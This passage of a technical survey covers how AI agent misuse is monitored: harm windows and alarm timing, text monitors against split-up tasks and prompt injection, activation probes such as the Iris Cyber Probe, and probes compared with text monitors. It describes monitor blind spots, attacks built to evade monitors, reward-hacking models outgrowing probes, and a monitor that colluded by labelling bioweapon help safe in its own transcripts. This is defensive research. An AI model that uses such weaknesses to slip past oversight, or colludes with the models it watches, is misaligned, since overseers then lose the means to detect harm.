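One of the split-up tasks shows how the harm window works. In a trace of 72 messages, the agent drafts an email that tricks a company's staff into sending their passwords (message 14). At message 25 it agrees to send the email. It then collects the passwords, logs in to the company's portal, and at message 68 mails financial data to the attacker. The window runs from message 25 to message 68. An alarm at message 14 counts as early, because an unsent draft does no harm. An alarm at message 71 counts as late. Half of the windows for split-up tasks are no longer than 10 messages. For injected instructions,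 the median window is 2 messages, which are the agent's decision to obey and the tool call that follows.

There are 1,164 harmful traces of split-up tasks, half of them with unrelated harmless requests mixed in, and 583 harmless traces. The injection traces include 1,881 in which the agent obeys the planted instruction and 947 in which it ignores it. The remaining 1,644 are for a separate test of refusals.

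The monitors differ in their view, cadence and scoring function, the three parts of the description introduced earlier. Four monitors built on Google's Gemma 4 model are enough to show the main results:

- Current message only. The monitor reads the agent's latest message and rates how harmful its action is.
- Whole history. After every message from anyone, the monitor rereads the conversation so far and rates how malicious the tasks are when taken together.
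- Whole history, judging the action. The monitor reads the same text but gives a score only after the agent's messages, and rates only the agent's latest action.
- Extract, then judge. After each of the agent's messages, one call copies out at least five suspicious quotes from the history. A second call sees only those quotes and the user's first message, and gives the score.

With false alarms limited to 10% of harmless traces, they performed as follows:

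| | Split-up tasks: AUROC | Recall | First alarm in window | Injected instructions: AUROC | Recall | First alarm in window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current message only | 0.904 | 78% | 33% | 0.921 | 82% | 62% |
| Whole history | 0.960 | 96% | 17% | 0.521 | none | none |
| Whole history, judging the action | 0.952 | 94% | 43% | 0.985 | 99.7% | 95% |
| Extract, then judge | 0.953 | 93% | 50% | 0.990 | 99.5% | 90% |

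"None" means that no threshold kept false alarms within the limit.

### Why more context made alarms early

On split-up tasks, the whole-history monitor had a higher AUROC than the current-message monitor with all nine models that ran both. This is expected because the attacker chooses requests that reveal little on their own. But the whole-history monitor placed its first alarm inside the window only half as often, and almost all the misplaced alarms were early.

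The way the benchmark counts alarms partly explains the whole-history monitor's low result. This monitor also scores the user's messages, and it often raised its alarm on the user's request, one message before the agent agreed to it and the window opened. When Pramod and colleagues counted only the scores on the agent's messages, the share of first alarms in the window rose from 17% to 41%, close to the 43% for the monitor that judges the action. A company that wants to block the action would rarely mind an alarm one message early, so the 17% makes this monitor look worse than it is.

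A monitor with the history can also detect where a task is heading. The researchers examined 21 early alarms from three monitors. Eighteen were on preparation, such as drafting the deceptive email or searching for a target's login details. Two were on steps that were already harmful, so the label was late, and one had no good reason. Most of these alarms flagged real trouble before there was anything harmful to block, so they would be premature as a reason to stop the agent but useful to a reviewer who can watch what happens next.

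In these tests, whether context harmed timing depended on how the threshold was chosen. In the table, the monitor that judges the action with the whole history (43%) does better than the one that sees only the current message (33%), but those figures use whichever permitted threshold gave the best timing on the test traces. A company has to choose its threshold beforehand. To imitate this, the researchers set each threshold from a random tenth of the harmless traces, and did so 500 times. The average share of first alarms in the window was then 36% for extract-then-judge, 33% for the current message only, 26% for judging the action with the whole history, and 4% for the whole-history monitor.

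The monitor with less context outperformed one with more. A stricter threshold can improve timing, since it may skip an early alarm and let the first one fall inside the window. But a company can't tell from harmless traces how strict to be, so if it wants well-timed alarms, it needs some harmful traces with marked windows when it sets the threshold.

The 10% limit is also generous. At 2%, five of the six combinations of threat and monitor, leaving out extract-then-judge, have no usable threshold because the scores are too coarse at the top. If a harmless trace gets the highest possible score, no threshold can exclude it without excluding everything. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, gave a single whole-number rating each time, so there was no threshold between 9 and 10 out of 10. On split-up tasks, a threshold of 9 flagged about 14% of harmless traces, while a threshold of 10 flagged none but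 caught only 55% of the harmful ones. Averaging several ratings gives a finer scale, but it can't help with a harmless trace that gets a 10 every time.

### What the monitor judges

On injected instructions, the whole-history monitor was barely better than guessing (0.521), while the monitor that judged the action from the same text was nearly perfect (0.985). Every injection trace contains the planted instruction, so only the agent's response distinguishes the traces where it follows the instruction from those where it ignores it. A monitor that rates the conversation as a whole reacts to the instruction in both cases, and this one gave the top score to 63% of the harmless traces.

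Another pair of prompts supports the same conclusion. With the first, the monitor judged whether the user's messages and the tool outputs were malicious. With the second, it also saw the agent's messages and judged the agent's latest action. The second prompt raised the AUROC on injections from 0.511 to 0.852 with Gemma 4, and from 0.617 to 0.987 with Alibaba's Qwen3.6.

A monitor's categories can limit it in a similar way. Llama Guard 4, a ready-made safety classifier from Meta, had an AUROC of 0.913 on split-up tasks but 0.803 on injections. Replacing its list of harmful content with the benchmark's policy barely changed its AUROC on injections (0.802). Neither the list nor the policy has a category for an agent that acts on an instruction its user never gave.

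### Is it better to show a monitor less?

Arike and colleagues (2026), in *How does information access affect LLM monitors' ability to detect sabotage?*, found that monitors often do better when shown less, and proposed the extract-then-judge method that Pramod and colleagues adapted. The benchmark only partly supports this finding. With Gemma 4, extraction gave the best timing on split-up tasks and reduced detection by almost nothing. With Qwen3.6, it lowered the AUROC from 0.962 to 0.919 compared with judging the action from the full history, and timing was slightly worse (48% against 51%). The current-message monitor is shown the least and had the lowest AUROC on split-up tasks with Gemma 4. A good selection of evidence seems to help, and how good the selection is depends on the model that makes it.

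Long sessions make selection more important. The benchmark's split-up tasks average about 30 messages, or 42 with harmless requests mixed in, and a coding agent can easily produce far more. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested seven monitors on synthetic sessions of 2 to 64 turns. Two were near-perfect on short sessions but barely better than chance on long ones. Because their short-session results did not predict this drop, a company has to test its monitor at the lengths its agents reach.

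More history may also not be enough if the monitor doesn't keep track of what it has found. Pramod and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Hills and colleagues, in which an agent spread a covert task over several proposed code changes. Monitors that only received more history missed it, but a monitor that kept a record of suspicious steps caught it. Combining evidence from more than one session can also help. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) found that monitors detected misuse earlier when they pooled weak signs across accounts than when they judged each session separately.

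### When the agent refuses

Pramod and colleagues tested whether monitors respond to what the agent does or to how the conversation sounds. They copied harmful traces up to a certain point and had the agent refuse there. In one version, the agent refused at what would have been its first harmful step, so it never did anything harmful.

Monitors that judge the agent's action still flagged 28% to 48% of these traces on most models, at thresholds that flagged at most 10% of ordinary harmless traces. They flagged preparation the agent had done before refusing, and almost never the refusal itself. The whole-history monitor did worse. With Gemma 4, it flagged 95% of the traces and gave the refusal an average suspicion score of 9.3 out of 10. When an agent declines because a series of requests looks like fraud, its refusal adds to the evidence of fraud in the history that the monitor rates.

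Whether an alarm on a refusal counts as false depends on what the alarm is used for. If it blocks an action, it is useless, because the agent was about to stop anyway. If it sends the account to a reviewer, the reviewer may want to know that the user asked for something harmful. Either way, somebody has to handle the extra alarms, and a threshold set only on ordinary work will produce more of them than planned if refusals are common. The test cases should therefore include refusals.

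### What synthetic traces and model-written labels leave open

Gemma 4 wrote the agent's part of the split-up tasks and completed the injection traces, which begin with recorded runs of other models. It also wrote the tool results, because no tools ran. For the split-up tasks, the researchers gave it the attacker's goal, which could have left clues that a real trace would lack. When they regenerated 50 traces without the goal, the AUROC on the first eight messages fell only from 0.885 to 0.881. Such clues therefore probably don't explain the results, but real tool outputs could still be harder to judge.

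The labels matter most for timing. In the split-up tasks, another language model, Claude Opus 5, labeled where the harm began, and no human annotator did so. A second model chose the same message in 27 of 40 traces. Such differences can change the results considerably. Opening the window four messages earlier raised the best monitor's share of well-timed alarms from 50% to 63%, and the whole-history monitor's from 17% to 44%. The order of the monitors stayed the same, so their ranking is more reliable than the percentages.

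The benchmark also can't show how monitors fare against an attacker who adapts. When the researchers had Gemma reword traces to avoid detection, at most 5 of 40 escaped in any test, but Gemma couldn't change what the agent had done. They contrast this with *SLEIGHT-Bench* (2026), a set of 40 attacks designed from the start to evade monitors. At a 1% false alarm rate, a monitor built on Claude Opus 4.6 missed 20 of them in all ten trials.

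### Timing on other tasks

Timing can look much better when the harm begins abruptly. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors on coding agents that work normally until one step breaks the rules, for example by installing a backdoor. Language models wrote these traces too, but people with security backgrounds reviewed every one. Their agreement on the step where the rule-breaking began was 0.82, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

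In the main test, on 108 harmful and 108 harmless traces, a language model that judged each step in context had a recall of 95% and a false alarm rate of 5.6%. Of the harmful traces it caught, it flagged 89% at the first bad step or within the next three. A set of 847 text patterns also had a high recall, 86%, but it flagged 78% of the harmless traces. Only 23% of its detections fell within the same window, compared with 24% for an alarm at a random step, so a monitor can have high recall without being able to locate the problem.

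A cascade of the two also did poorly, with a false alarm rate of 44%, because the patterns could raise an alarm on their own when a match seemed certain. A quick first stage is safer if it can only pass cases to the next stage.

The 89% figure somewhat overstates performance for decisions that can't wait. Detection three steps after the first bad one may be soon enough to stop a program that wastes computing power, but not to stop an upload. Data theft was also among the harder categories, with 78% of detections on time, compared with 100% for destructive actions.

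Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *StepSafe*, use a window better suited to irreversible harm. It opens when the risk first becomes visible and closes at the last step where intervention would still prevent the harm. The draft of the deceptive email would probably fall inside this window, although it comes too early for the window in Pramod and colleagues' benchmark. The *StepSafe* monitor can let the agent continue, stop it, or pause the task to ask a question. Its training rewards asking when a concern first appears, but at the last moment it rewards only stopping. This is a sensible way to use early alarms, since asking about a suspicious draft is much less disruptive than ending the session.

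In tests on five sets of agent traces, the smaller version of this monitor failed to intervene in time on 27.6% of harmful traces and interrupted 20% of harmless ones. Claude Sonnet 5, given instructions but no special training, did better on both counts (22.2% and 11.5%). Two monitors designed to judge whole trajectories, AgentDoG and ShieldAgent, missed the fewest harmful traces (8.2% and 4.7%), but they did this by flagging 59% and 65% of the harmless ones.

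*ActBench* (2026) ran a version of AgentDoG at every step of 300 malicious cases. AgentDoG had caught 11% of them by the first step, 44% by step 10 and 56% by step 17, where it levelled off. Llama Guard 4, which judged only the immediate text, reached 18%. The gap is consistent with context improving detection, but given the false alarms described above, some of AgentDoG's early catches may come from a general tendency to raise alarms.

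### What it costs to look again

Pramod and colleagues give a formula for the cost of monitoring one trace. In slightly simpler notation, it is

cost = p_in · Σ V_t + p_out · N · Σ W_t,

where the sums run over the moments t at which the monitor gives a score. V_t is the number of tokens it reads at that moment and W_t the number it writes in one answer. N is the number of answers it averages, and p_in and p_out are the prices per token read and written. The view sets the size of each V_t, and the cadence sets how many terms there are.

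Take the coding session from the first section, with 6,000 tokens and 20 actions, and suppose that each action and its result take up 300 tokens. Leaving aside the monitor's own instructions, the amount it has to read is:

| What the monitor reads and when | Tokens read, 20 actions | Tokens read, 200 actions |
|---|---|---|
| Only the current action, at every action | 6,000 | 60,000 |
| Whole history, at every action | 63,000 | 6,030,000 |
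| Whole history, at every fifth action | 15,000 | 1,230,000 |
| Whole history, once at the end | 6,000 | 60,000 |

If the session becomes ten times as long, a monitor that rereads the history at every action processes almost a hundred times as much text. Checking every fifth action cuts that to about a fifth in the long session, but it can let through up to four actions before the next check. The upload at action 14 would not be checked until action 15, when strangers could already have the file.

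Extract-then-judge doesn't avoid this growth. It lets the judge focus on a short extract, but it doesn't save the company money, because the extractor still rereads the whole history each time and every score takes at least two calls.

Having the monitor write out longer reasoning mostly raises the second term. Pramod and colleagues compared four prompts with and without step-by-step reasoning. With Gemma 4, reasoning used 49 to 80 times as many output tokens, where they recorded the count, and raised the AUROC on split-up tasks by 0.013 to 0.036. With Qwen3.6, it used 38 to 113 times as many and lowered the AUROC for all four prompts. On injections, asking about the agent's action instead of the whole conversation made a far larger difference than reasoning did, and needed fewer calls.

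Using a smaller model as the monitor also saves compute, but how well it works depends on the threat. On split-up tasks, even a monitor with 2 billion parameters kept an AUROC of at least 0.90 when it read the whole history. On injections, the monitor that judges the action raised well-timed alarms in 94% of cases with 27 billion parameters, but only 26% with 2 billion.

### Stopping a reply while the model writes it

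Besides the mathematics problems described earlier, Schirmer and colleagues tried their single-threshold monitor on two sets of harmful text.

A small model trained to recognise harm token by token caught nearly all the harmful single replies. On conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into harmful answers, Llama Guard gave a score after each turn and caught fewer than 80%. False alarms stayed within the chosen limit in both tests, and alarms again came earlier than those of the accumulating monitors.

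The researchers attribute the difference in recall to the scores. Only one of the two models had learned to judge unfinished text of exactly this kind. Because the texts differed too, the result doesn't establish that checking every token is better than checking every turn.

The same method can limit misses instead of false alarms, which might suit a monitor whose alarms only trigger a second check. On the mathematics problems, a tight limit on misses led to many false alarms, especially on solutions from the stronger of the two models. A single threshold also doesn't adjust for scores that shift as the text grows. Schirmer and colleagues suggest a separate threshold for each step, which would need enough test cases that reach the later steps.

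## Tests of activation monitors: judging by token, chunk or whole conversation

A probe can score every token of a session and still fail to identify which part was harmful. Its granularity depends on three units that builders choose separately: the stretch of text that gets a score, the stretch that one training label covers, and the stretch over which the company counts false alarms, called the alarm unit. A result for one unit can look very different when restated for another.

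*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes the Iris Cyber Probe, which detects hacking misuse. The probe scores every token, but it was trained on chunk labels, and its threshold is set to limit false alarms on whole traces. At one threshold, it caught 93.1% of harmful chunks, while a text monitor built on Kimi K3 caught 72.7%. The probe caught 94.1% of harmful traces and the text monitor caught 92.6%. At this threshold, the two are almost equally good at picking out sessions for review, but the probe is better at finding the harmful part.

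Training labels often cover more text than a score does. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) note that people label a whole exchange between user and model, but a monitor that runs while the model writes needs a score at every token. The label on a harmful exchange doesn't show which tokens made it harmful. The probe has to learn this during training, and what it learns depends heavily on how it combines, or pools, its token scores.

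### What pooling does to a short burst

In the first section's example, 40 suspicious tokens scored 0.9 and the rest scored 0.05. The mean was too low to reveal the burst, while a single stray token at 0.95 was enough to produce a high maximum. Several methods fall between the mean and the maximum.

An exponential moving average updates after every token:

m_t = α · s_t + (1 − α) · m_{t−1},

where s_t is the new token's score and α is the weight on it. The monitor uses the highest value that this average reaches. An attention probe averages the whole session with learned weights. He and colleagues average the scores in every window of 16 tokens and then take the mean of the eight highest windows. For the invented session, these methods give:

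| Method | Burst in 6,000 tokens | Burst in 60,000 tokens | One stray token in 6,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving average, α = 50% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Moving average, α = 10% | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.14 |
| Attention, suspicious tokens weighted 100 times as much | 0.39 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Mean of the eight highest windows | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.11 |

With a smaller α, the moving average is less affected by a stray token but reacts more slowly. It needs two suspicious tokens to pass 0.5 when α is 50%, and eight when α is 10%. Eight tokens are usually only part of a command, so this delay hardly matters for blocking an action.

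Attention probes work less well on long sessions, because more ordinary tokens share the weight. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* reports that they also raised too many alarms on long harmless inputs. Its remedy is a hard maximum, in which each of several scoring directions contributes only its highest score on any token. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) uses a similar design to catch models that cheat during training. In that paper's early experiments, the model's responses grew longer during training, which was enough to evade probes that averaged over tokens or used only the last one.

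Another weakness of the last token is that its activations hold the earlier text only in compressed and filtered form, as *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) points out. Pooling over the sequence can therefore recover signals that no single position keeps.

Monitors that use the maximum score, or something close to it, are prone to false alarms on sensitive words. Experts who discuss pathogens for good reasons use the same terms as people who want to misuse pathogens, and a few such terms can produce very high scores. He et al. therefore require eight windows to agree. On biology conversations with false alarms limited to 1%, their method raised recall by about 36% relative to strong comparison probes. However, neighbouring windows overlap, so all eight can fit into 23 tokens, and one phrase full of technical terms could still produce high scores in all of them. A training penalty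 discourages isolated spikes, but only in harmless exchanges, because the evidence in a harmful conversation may be in several separate places.

The improvement nearly disappeared on more general high-stakes conversations, where it was at most 1.1 percentage points over the starting probe on a measure that emphasises low false alarm rates. Those conversations average about 300 tokens, compared with about 3,000 for the biology and chemistry ones. He and colleagues also suspect that the looser definitions of harm in the general conversations played a part.

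The Iris probe uses recurrence, which means that it keeps a small memory and updates it at every token. Its type of recurrent network, a minGRU, resembles the moving average above:

h_t = (1 − z_t) · h_{t−1} + z_t · c_t.

Here h is the memory, c_t is what the current token would add to it, and z_t replaces the fixed α. The probe computes z_t from the token, separately for each of the 128 numbers in its memory, so it can learn to ignore routine output and retain important information. In the coding session, the probe could in principle detect the customer records at action 11 and still have a trace of them in memory at action 14.

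### The Iris Cyber Probe

Reflection AI built both the probe and the monitored model, Beam, and ran the tests. The probe has about 350,000 parameters, compared with Beam's 501 billion. The probe reads one layer of Beam and reduces each token's 5,120 activations to 64 numbers before updating its memory.

The monitor was trained on 52,387 conversations with a median length of about 19,000 tokens. Some came from automated attacks on AI agents, others from deployment and outside vendors. A language model divided them into chunks and answered a fixed series of policy questions about each chunk, which produced about one million labels. If the answers were ambiguous, the chunk was left unlabelled. A harmful chunk can contain both a command and the reasoning that leads to it, so an alarm during the reasoning counts as correct.

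The test set had 6,282 traces, with 25,004 harmful and 91,585 harmless chunks. Alfano and colleagues set each monitor's threshold to flag at most 5% of harmless traces in a separate validation set. On the test set, the results were:

| | Harmful chunks caught | Harmless chunks flagged | Harmful traces caught | Harmless traces flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris (recurrent probe) | 93.1% | 10.8% | 94.1% | 5.4% |
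| Probe without memory | 83.3% | 8.7% | 92.7% | 5.3% |
| Attention probe | 88.4% | 16.7% | 93.0% | 6.0% |
| Kimi K3 text monitor | 72.7% | 7.2% | 92.6% | 5.9% |

Iris flagged more harmless chunks than the text monitor did, which makes its lead in recall look larger than it is. But it also ranked chunks better, with an AUROC of 0.884 against 0.781 for Kimi K3. Alfano and colleagues restrict this AUROC to false alarm rates up to 10% and rescale it so that guessing still gives 0.5. With a stricter threshold, set to flag 1% of harmless validation traces, Iris also led clearly on whole traces, catching 80.2% of the harmful ones against 73.3% for the best text monitor.

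The attention probe did worse at ranking chunks (0.786) than the probe with no memory (0.835), probably because it averages over everything so far. Once a harmful passage has received a high weight, the score can stay high while the agent does harmless work.

**What the labels taught.** To test the label unit on its own, Alfano and colleagues trained the same recurrent network twice, once with a label for each chunk and once with a single label for each trace. On the restricted AUROC, one matched pair of probes scored:

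| Training labels | Finding harmful requests | Finding harmful assistance | Finding harmful traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per chunk | 0.900 | 0.863 | 0.947 |
| One per trace | 0.641 | 0.614 | 0.958 |

Two more pairs of probes, trained at different learning rates, showed the same pattern. The training method explains much of it. Training raises the scores of the highest-scoring tokens in a harmful stretch and lowers them in a harmless one. When each trace has only one label, training doesn't lower the scores of harmless chunks in a harmful trace. The probe therefore learns to detect that something in the session is wrong. That is enough for sending the session to a reviewer, and works slightly better than training on chunk labels, but it is a poor basis for blocking an action, even though both probes score every token.

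Of the 2,828 harmful traces, the first alarm fell within the first harmful chunk in 1,586, before it in 279 and after it in 795, while 168 had no alarm. In about a third of harmful traces, the first harmful chunk had therefore ended without any alarm. The overall figure of 93.1% is much better because a harmful trace has about nine harmful chunks on average, and most of them come after the harm has begun, when it is probably easier to recognise. A late alarm can still be useful if the first harmful chunk was only the user's request. But if a session has a single harmful action, such as the upload at action 14, the monitor has no later harmful chunk to detect.

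Iris also flagged 21.0% of the chunks labelled harmless in traces that contained harm elsewhere, but only 0.8% in entirely harmless traces. When the researchers read some of these flagged chunks, many seemed harmful, so the labels may be partly wrong. The researchers did not change the labels or the reported results.

The labels also complicate the comparison with text monitors. The training and test data were both labelled by the same procedure, which used several model calls per chunk. Iris was trained on a million examples labelled this way, while each text monitor used one call and a written policy. Some of the 20-point gap may therefore reflect how well a monitor imitates the labelling procedure.

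On 1,000 harmful and 750 harmless standalone requests, Iris had the highest AUROC, but all three text monitors ranked requests better at false alarm rates below 10%. At the 5% setting, Iris caught 78.7% of the harmful requests and flagged 5.7% of the harmless ones, while Kimi K3 caught 75.5% and flagged 2.9%.

Text monitors also flagged fewer ordinary coding sessions. Out of 3,217 harmless sessions from real users, Iris flagged 18 (0.56%) and Kimi K3 flagged one. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Iris checked every token while the text monitors usually judged each session once, with their own thresholds for whole sessions. Still, if a company needs only one verdict per session, this result favours a text monitor.

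The probe's false alarm rate varied greatly with the kind of traffic. The threshold that flagged 0.56% of those coding sessions flagged 6.9% of harmless deployment traces and about 19% of a small set from the security company Gray Swan. Training data also mattered. A probe trained only on the synthetic attack campaign scored 0.698 on deployment and vendor traces, while one trained on a mixture of sources, with slightly fewer chunks, scored 0.836.

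Alfano and colleagues also replayed 15,507 attacks by an automated attacker, 1,282 of which had succeeded against Beam. Iris flagged 1,195 of the successful attacks, nearly all before Beam began its answer. This lowered the success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%. Iris still missed at least one successful attack for 16 of the 88 harmful goals. The attacker never received feedback from Iris, so the replay doesn't show how well the probe would do against someone trying to evade it.

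### Reading activations while the model runs

Iris needs about 0.7 million arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 208 billion for each new token read by a text monitor built on Kimi K3. But running a probe still adds work and delay, since the server has to collect the activations, score them and hold back each token until its score arrives.

With 64 simultaneous users and Beam running on four GPUs, running the probe on one of those GPUs reduced output by 4.8% and raised the median wait for the first token from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe its own fifth GPU cut the loss of output to 0.6%, but output per GPU fell by about 20%, because five GPUs produced slightly less than four did without the probe. Sharing a GPU is therefore better if GPUs are scarce.

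Holding tokens back is necessary only if the monitor must be able to stop them. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes a software library, built at Khatri's own company, that offers two ways to read activations. Inline reading runs the probe as part of generation, so it can end a request. The operator can set a time limit for the probe and choose whether the model continues or stops if the probe exceeds it. Delayed reading queues the activations while the model continues generating.

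A probe that reads activations after a delay can lose data if it falls behind the model. Khatri tested a deliberately slow probe that took about twice as long per token as the model did. The model kept its speed when the queue could discard activations, but the probe missed about half of them. When the model had to wait for space in the queue, the probe received every activation and output fell by 53%. Lost activations matter most when the signal is a short burst, which the probe may miss entirely, and when the probe is recurrent, because its memory then has gaps.

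Even inline reading may not stop a model at the exact token that triggers the alarm. On vLLM, a widely used server that processes requests in batches, Khatri expects at least one more token to appear, and waiting for a slow probe holds up every request in the batch. Khatri found no slowdown beyond ordinary variation with normal probes, but the test used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on a laptop processor. It gives little idea of the slowdown on a GPU, where each token takes far less time.

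The right choice depends on what the scores will be used to decide. A probe that only selects sessions for review can run with a delay. To block a harmful upload, a company could let the probe lag while the agent writes the command, then wait for the remaining scores before executing the command. The probe needs to score each token before it is sent only if the company wants to stop harmful text before the user sees it.

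### Marking invented names and facts

Chunks can still be long, and some errors are only a few tokens. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to find entities, such as names, dates and citations, that a model had invented. Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web for each entity in a set of long answers and labelled it as supported or not, and every token in the entity received that label.

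Token labels of this kind can be too broad, since perhaps only the last digits of "born in 2002" are wrong. Training therefore began with a penalty on every token and gradually shifted to a penalty on the highest score within each entity. Under the second penalty, an unsupported entity needs only one high-scoring token, while every token in a supported entity should score low. The tests also used an entity's highest token score as its overall score.

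On long answers from Llama 3.3 70B, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.87. Training small changes into Llama itself raised this to 0.90. Those changes can alter how the model writes, but an additional training penalty can limit this. The comparison method, semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ, had an AUROC of 0.71.

At a false alarm rate of 10%, the best probe caught about 72% of invented entities. This rate is measured per entity, so an answer with 30 correct entities would have three false flags on average. That might be tolerable if flags only add light highlighting for a reader, but not if they stop the answer. When Obeso and colleagues let the probe stop a model from answering factual questions, achieving a meaningful reduction in wrong answers also meant losing about half of the right ones.

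Errors in the labels limit what can be concluded from these figures. A person who checked 50 labels agreed with 84% of them. In a test with planted errors, the labelling procedure found 80.6% of the errors and wrongly marked 15.8% of the unchanged entities. Some false statements contain no invented entity, for example when a real person is credited with someone else's real discovery. Obeso and colleagues describe these relational errors as the main limitation of their approach.

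Probes trained on short answers had an AUROC about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long ones. Probes trained on long answers lost less than 0.05 on short ones. A company that monitors long reports therefore can't rely on labels from short questions, although those are much easier to produce. Transfer between models worked better. A probe's AUROC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower when its model read another model's answers instead of its own, so most of the signal seems to be available to any capable model that reads the text.

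In later work, *Features as Rewards* (2026) uses one probe to decide whether neighbouring tokens belong to the same entity and another to judge the whole entity. Further probes grade the model's corrections and retractions, and these grades are used as training rewards. There is good reason to judge the whole entity. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) notes that probes score lower when they must judge each token than when they judge a full response. It also cites Snel and Oh (2025), who found that the model's uncertainty about its next word detected the first token of an invented passage fairly well but was close to guessing on the tokens after it.

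*Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2026) tests small language models as detectors of reasoning errors. They score each token by reading the finished text rather than the activations of the model that wrote it. On a set of mathematics problems, the smallest detector, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored 63.6 out of 100 at marking the faulty tokens, compared with 55.1 for a general model with 32 billion parameters. However, it wrongly marked about 5% of tokens in correct solutions, compared with 0.2% for the general model. A detector with 8 billion parameters reduced this to about 1.3% but was hardly better than the smallest detector at finding the faults on these problems.

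### Spending more computation on hard cases

The probes so far do the same amount of work on every input of a given length. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, propose one that stops early when a case is clear. It starts with an ordinary linear score for the activations z and can add further terms:

score = w₀ + w · z + Σ λᵣ(uᵣ · z)² + …

The squared terms let the probe respond to combinations of activations, and later terms use third, fourth and fifth powers. Training fits the terms one power at a time and freezes the earlier ones, so the probe still works if it stops after any power. In use, the probe converts its score into a probability after each power and stops if the probability is far enough from 50%.

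On average, the full probe was only slightly better than a linear probe. Oldfield and colleagues tested it on harmful prompts with four models and report F1, which combines recall with the share of alarms that are real. F1 rose from 88.0 to 88.9 on Gemma 3, from 85.5 to 85.6 on Qwen3, and by a little over one point on the other two. Some categories improved much more, with accuracy almost 10 percentage points higher on requests for private information about individuals. Adding a term to the probe sometimes lowered performance.

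Stopping early kept most of the benefit with only slightly more computation than a linear probe needs. But the full version has only about 1.4 million parameters and runs once per prompt, so stopping early saves very little computation compared with what the monitored model uses. The stopping rule may also need adjusting. A company with a strict limit on false alarms would probably raise an alarm only at a probability well above 50%, and cases near that threshold are the ones worth more computation.

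The probe also classifies the average of the activations across the entire prompt. Extra terms can refine that classification, but they can't show where in the prompt the harmful content is, and they are unlikely to detect a short burst of it that averaging has diluted.

Running a second step only on difficult inputs saves more computation when that step is computationally intensive. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes a cascade in which a language model checks only the roughly 8% of inputs with middling probe scores. The combination had a lower error rate than either monitor alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide.

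## Comparisons of internal readouts with text monitors on the same task

A company that already runs a text monitor can't judge what a probe would add from the probe's score alone. Real text monitors are far from perfect, so a probe may catch things they miss, though a perfect reader of the full text would gain nothing from the activations. A probe may also catch the same things for much less money.

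### The arguments on each side

The research organisation FAR.AI makes the broadest case for internal readouts in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026). Its deception team argues that a strategically deceptive model probably has to represent the truth it is hiding, so its activations should contain evidence of the deception even when its text doesn't. This would matter more if newer models' written reasoning were harder to read. The team also worries that language models used as text monitors could collude with the models they monitor. It trained a monitor that classified nearly every transcript accurately but labelled help with bioweapons as safe whenever it had written the transcript itself. A linear probe can't collude in this way because it has no goals.

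Other supporters make narrower claims. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues argue that probes need almost no extra computation and make different mistakes from text monitors. In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) add that a probe can give a warning before a model finishes reasoning.

Objections to probes come largely from people who build or test them. Google's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* reports that probes often fail on inputs unlike their training data, though Google uses them to screen requests to Gemini. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) points out that a probe is tied to one version of a model and may stop working after an update. Gao warns against inferring intent from correlation, since a probe may predict bad behaviour without detecting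 any plan behind it.

### Similar accuracy with far less computation

The claim about computation has the strongest support. McKenzie and colleagues tested monitors on conversations in which a model's output, such as medical or investment advice, could have serious consequences. They trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B's activations from synthetic conversations and tested them on six datasets from other sources. The text monitors were language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The researchers gave some of them written instructions and fine-tuned others on the same synthetic conversations.

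The best probes had a mean AUROC above 0.91, about the same as text monitors with 8 to 12 billion parameters, while using roughly a millionth of the computation, counting only the computation in the probe itself. The largest text monitors ranked conversations better than the probes did. With false alarms limited to 1%, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations, compared with 55% for the best text monitor. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that probes shouldn't interrupt users on their own at this level of accuracy, and recommend using them as a first filter, where a false alarm only leads to a second check.

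Training the probes on just 32 additional labelled conversations from the realistic test sources also improved them significantly, and with more of these conversations they overtook the 70-billion-parameter text monitor. But the researchers didn't give the fine-tuned text monitors the extra conversations, so the result doesn't show that probes adapt better than text monitors.

Google's comparison, on requests for help with hacking, had a similar result. It combined false alarms and missed attacks into one weighted error rate, giving the most weight to false alarms on ordinary requests. The selected probe had an error of 2.6%, compared with 2.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash as a text monitor and 3.7% for the smaller Flash-Lite. The probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language models.

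### Do probes and text monitors make different mistakes?

McKenzie and colleagues combined a probe with a text monitor by sending the cases with middling probe scores to the monitor and averaging the two scores. Sending 40% of cases to a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter monitor worked as well as running that monitor on every case. Combining the scores helped even when the text monitor was worse than the probe, which suggests that the two make different mistakes.

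Adding a probe improved the other text monitors, but not the best one, Llama 3.3 70B with a written instruction. There it saved a great deal of computation without improving the monitor's best result. So a probe may make a mediocre text monitor more accurate but only save computation with a good one. Two text monitors that make different mistakes can also improve each other, so the gain from combining a probe with a text monitor doesn't establish that the probe found anything missing from the text.

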